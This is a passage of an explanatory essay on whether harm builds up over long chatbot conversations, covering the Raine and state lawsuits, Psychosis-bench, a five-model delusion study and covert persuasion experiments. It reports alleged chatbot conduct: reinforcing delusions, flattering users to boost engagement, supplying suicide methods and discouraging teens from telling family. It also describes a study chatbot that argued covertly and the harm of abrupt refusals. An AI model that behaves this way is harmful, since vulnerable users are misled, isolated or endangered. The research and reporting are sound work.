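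OpenAI chose other remedies. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Decoder reported that after an update in October 2025, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependence. OpenAI put reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95%. If that figure describes single replies and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 20 difficult replies could be as high as 64%.

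OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a memory that covers several chats. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the original rates of safe responses. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves four times as many unsafe responses.

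Anthropic published results from multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm in December 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that Anthropic reported overall rates, so readers can't see whether Claude's replies got worse as the conversations went on. OpenAI's October 2025 results did compare replies across 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more stable.

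### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI over both what ChatGPT wrote and what the company failed to do. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The complaint alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

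The family says that OpenAI's systems recorded this decline. According to a passage of the suit quoted by Tech Policy Press, the systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. The suit also alleges, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. DeVilling's experiment with the watermarked photograph found a block of roughly that kind, which also stopped harmless image requests.

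OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had experienced significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

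The hundred referrals are compatible with the alleged failure to intervene. A check that scored each reply separately could count every referral as a success, even if the user's messages were getting worse.

If the numbers in the complaint are right, however, the case doesn't meet the formal definition of accumulated risk, which requires every turn to score below the gate's threshold. A gate that acted at 90% confidence would have been triggered 23 times, and one that acted at 50% would have been triggered 181 times. By the complaint's account, OpenAI's systems detected the danger, but the response to it failed. A monitor with memory would still have helped, because a tenfold increase is a more specific warning than any single flag. It's impossible to tell from the complaint how often such a warning would be wrong, because that depends on how many other users produced a similar pattern and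 recovered.

### The state suits

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT allegedly sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they had told it (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

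Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory of past chats reinforces whatever a user has shared and draws the user into more engagement. Memory would then be part of the harm, whereas OpenAI's safety summaries use it as a protection. Both claims can be true, because a system can remember a user's belief to agree with it or to notice that it is becoming more extreme. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

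OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Fortune adds that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the newer version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

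These cases may not settle whether long conversations cause harm. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A court could rule on that charge without determining how much any conversation contributed to a user's illness or death.

### The case for judging the whole path

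Morrin and colleagues argue that tests of mental-health safety should assess the course of a conversation instead of its last reply. One test they describe, Psychosis-bench, scores each reply 0 if it grounds the user in reality, 1 if it perpetuates a delusion and 2 if it amplifies one. Suppose one model's six replies score 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, while another model scores 0 every time. A test that scored only the last reply would rate the two models equally, although the first perpetuated or amplified a delusion in three replies.

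An average separates those two models but ignores order. The sequences 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 have the same average, but the first improves and the second gets worse. Morrin and colleagues therefore want tests to report when the first warning sign appears, whether the model corrects itself and how long a safety intervention lasts.

Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns and Psychosis-bench runs for 12, but harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues accept that short tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but want researchers to calibrate short tests against long conversations.

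The argument is convincing about what a test of only the last reply misses. It is less useful for identifying which paths are dangerous, because nobody has yet linked many transcripts to what happened to the users. To collect that evidence, Morrin and colleagues propose asking people after a chat how certain they are, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track their sleep and behavior. They also propose that patients donate transcripts, with consent, for researchers to link to health records.

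### One delusional history and five models

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how a long conversation history changes a model's replies. A researcher talked with GPT-5 Instant while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The conversation lasted 116 turns by the study's count. The researchers then gave five models the same test prompts with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. They presented GPT-5 Instant's replies to each model as if that model had written them.

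The prompts included requests for support in stopping psychiatric medication or withdrawing from family. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behavior, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and four kinds of safe behavior, such as questioning the delusion or directing Lee to outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
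| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew longer. Part of the last increase may come from a change in the prompts, because the published averages are consistent only if the final score includes three prompts that the shorter conditions lacked. Even if all three received the maximum score, the 12 shared prompts would still average about 1.90.

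The two safest models improved with the same history that made GPT-4o worse. A long conversation can therefore help a good model recognize a risk, and doesn't necessarily weaken its safeguards. A request for advice about seeing less of one's family is ambiguous as a first message, but much less so after 116 turns about a simulated world.

These results describe models from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. The researchers collected only one answer for nearly every combination of model, prompt and history, and the raters knew how much history each answer followed. The safer models were also given a conversation they might never have produced, since their own early replies could have steered Lee elsewhere. Lee was fictional, so the experiment did not measure how the models' answers affected a real person.

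### When ending the conversation does harm

Blocking an attacker's request withholds something he could misuse, but ending a conversation with someone in crisis may take away the only contact they have at that moment. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist who walks out when the discussion gets hard. They cite research that links early or imposed endings of therapy to worse outcomes, and studies in which callers to crisis lines often improved while they stayed in contact. They acknowledge that none of this proves a particular chatbot rule does harm.

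This changes how a system should choose among graded responses. A harsh response to a user in distress can do damage even when the alarm is correct, so a more accurate detector wouldn't solve the problem.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. Their complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule of outright refusal with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation".

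The assistant can withhold any detail about methods, explain why, keep talking and help the user reach somebody who can be with them in person. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models often did something like this, and took responsibility for the earlier replies so that a change of course would not feel like a betrayal. Continuing the conversation this way seems a better default than stopping suddenly, but no trial has compared the two in people at risk.

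In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. It was considering letting users authorize ChatGPT in advance to contact someone they trust. Users could then choose who finds out, though a person who has become isolated may have nobody to name.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

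All of this assumes that many small influences add up to a large one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that assumption on political opinion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

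The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The true covert effect could be close to zero, because with three groups of equal size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis took people's earlier answers into account.

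Secrecy probably doesn't explain the covert chatbot's weak result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people beforehand that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, so hiding the aim should have made the covert chatbot more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, so they saw few of its arguments. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

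A single measurement at eight weeks can't establish how far opinion would move later, because that depends heavily on how quickly the effect fades. If nothing fades, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks grows to 0.22 in a year. If 30% of the accumulated shift fades every week, the total levels off at about 0.036.

Other experiments also suggest that influence on beliefs doesn't simply accumulate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One conversation could substantially raise or lower belief, but a later correction reversed the increase. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots that argued against people's political views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, while chatbots that tried to strengthen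 those views did not increase it. This is some evidence that agreement doesn't steadily strengthen a belief, at least for ordinary political opinions.

### From political opinions to distress and delusion

The persuasion result is a good reason to measure whether risk accumulates before assuming that it does. But it doesn't show that long conversations can't worsen a delusion or a crisis.

A user with a delusion may bring it up all day, which is far more exposure than in the experiment, where the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. The chatbot also argued against what people believed, whereas an agreeable assistant goes along with what the user believes.

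Conviction may also feed on itself, if a more convinced user gets more emphatic agreement and becomes more convinced as a result. In a fading sum, each total keeps a share d of the one before, and d is below 1. If the feedback outweighs the fading, d rises above 1 and the total no longer levels off. Over 50 turns, an initial conviction shrinks to 8% of its strength when d is 0.95, but grows to more than 11 times its strength when d is 1.05. A small difference between two people, or between two models, could then determine whether an odd idea fades or grows stronger.

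Nobody has measured d. Nicholls and colleagues cite chat logs in which users who expressed attachment to a model, or called it conscious, often received similar claims in reply and then kept talking for much longer. This is consistent with a loop, but a user who was already becoming ill might both write such messages and talk longer. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. The timing doesn't establish that chatbot use was the cause, and published cases are probably more dramatic than average. Another review, *Characterizing the spiral*, states that little is known about the exact mechanisms.

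An average over thousands of ordinary users can also hide a severe effect on a few. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, a figure that includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. At that rate, 900 million users would include about 630,000 such people, but an experiment with 3,160 participants would include about two, too few to noticeably change an average.

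To find out whether chatbots make such people worse, researchers would have to study those people directly. They can't ethically assign patients to a chatbot that encourages delusions, but they could compare two cautious designs. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments that vary how agreeable a chatbot is and how it ends a difficult conversation, then measure the effects on users.
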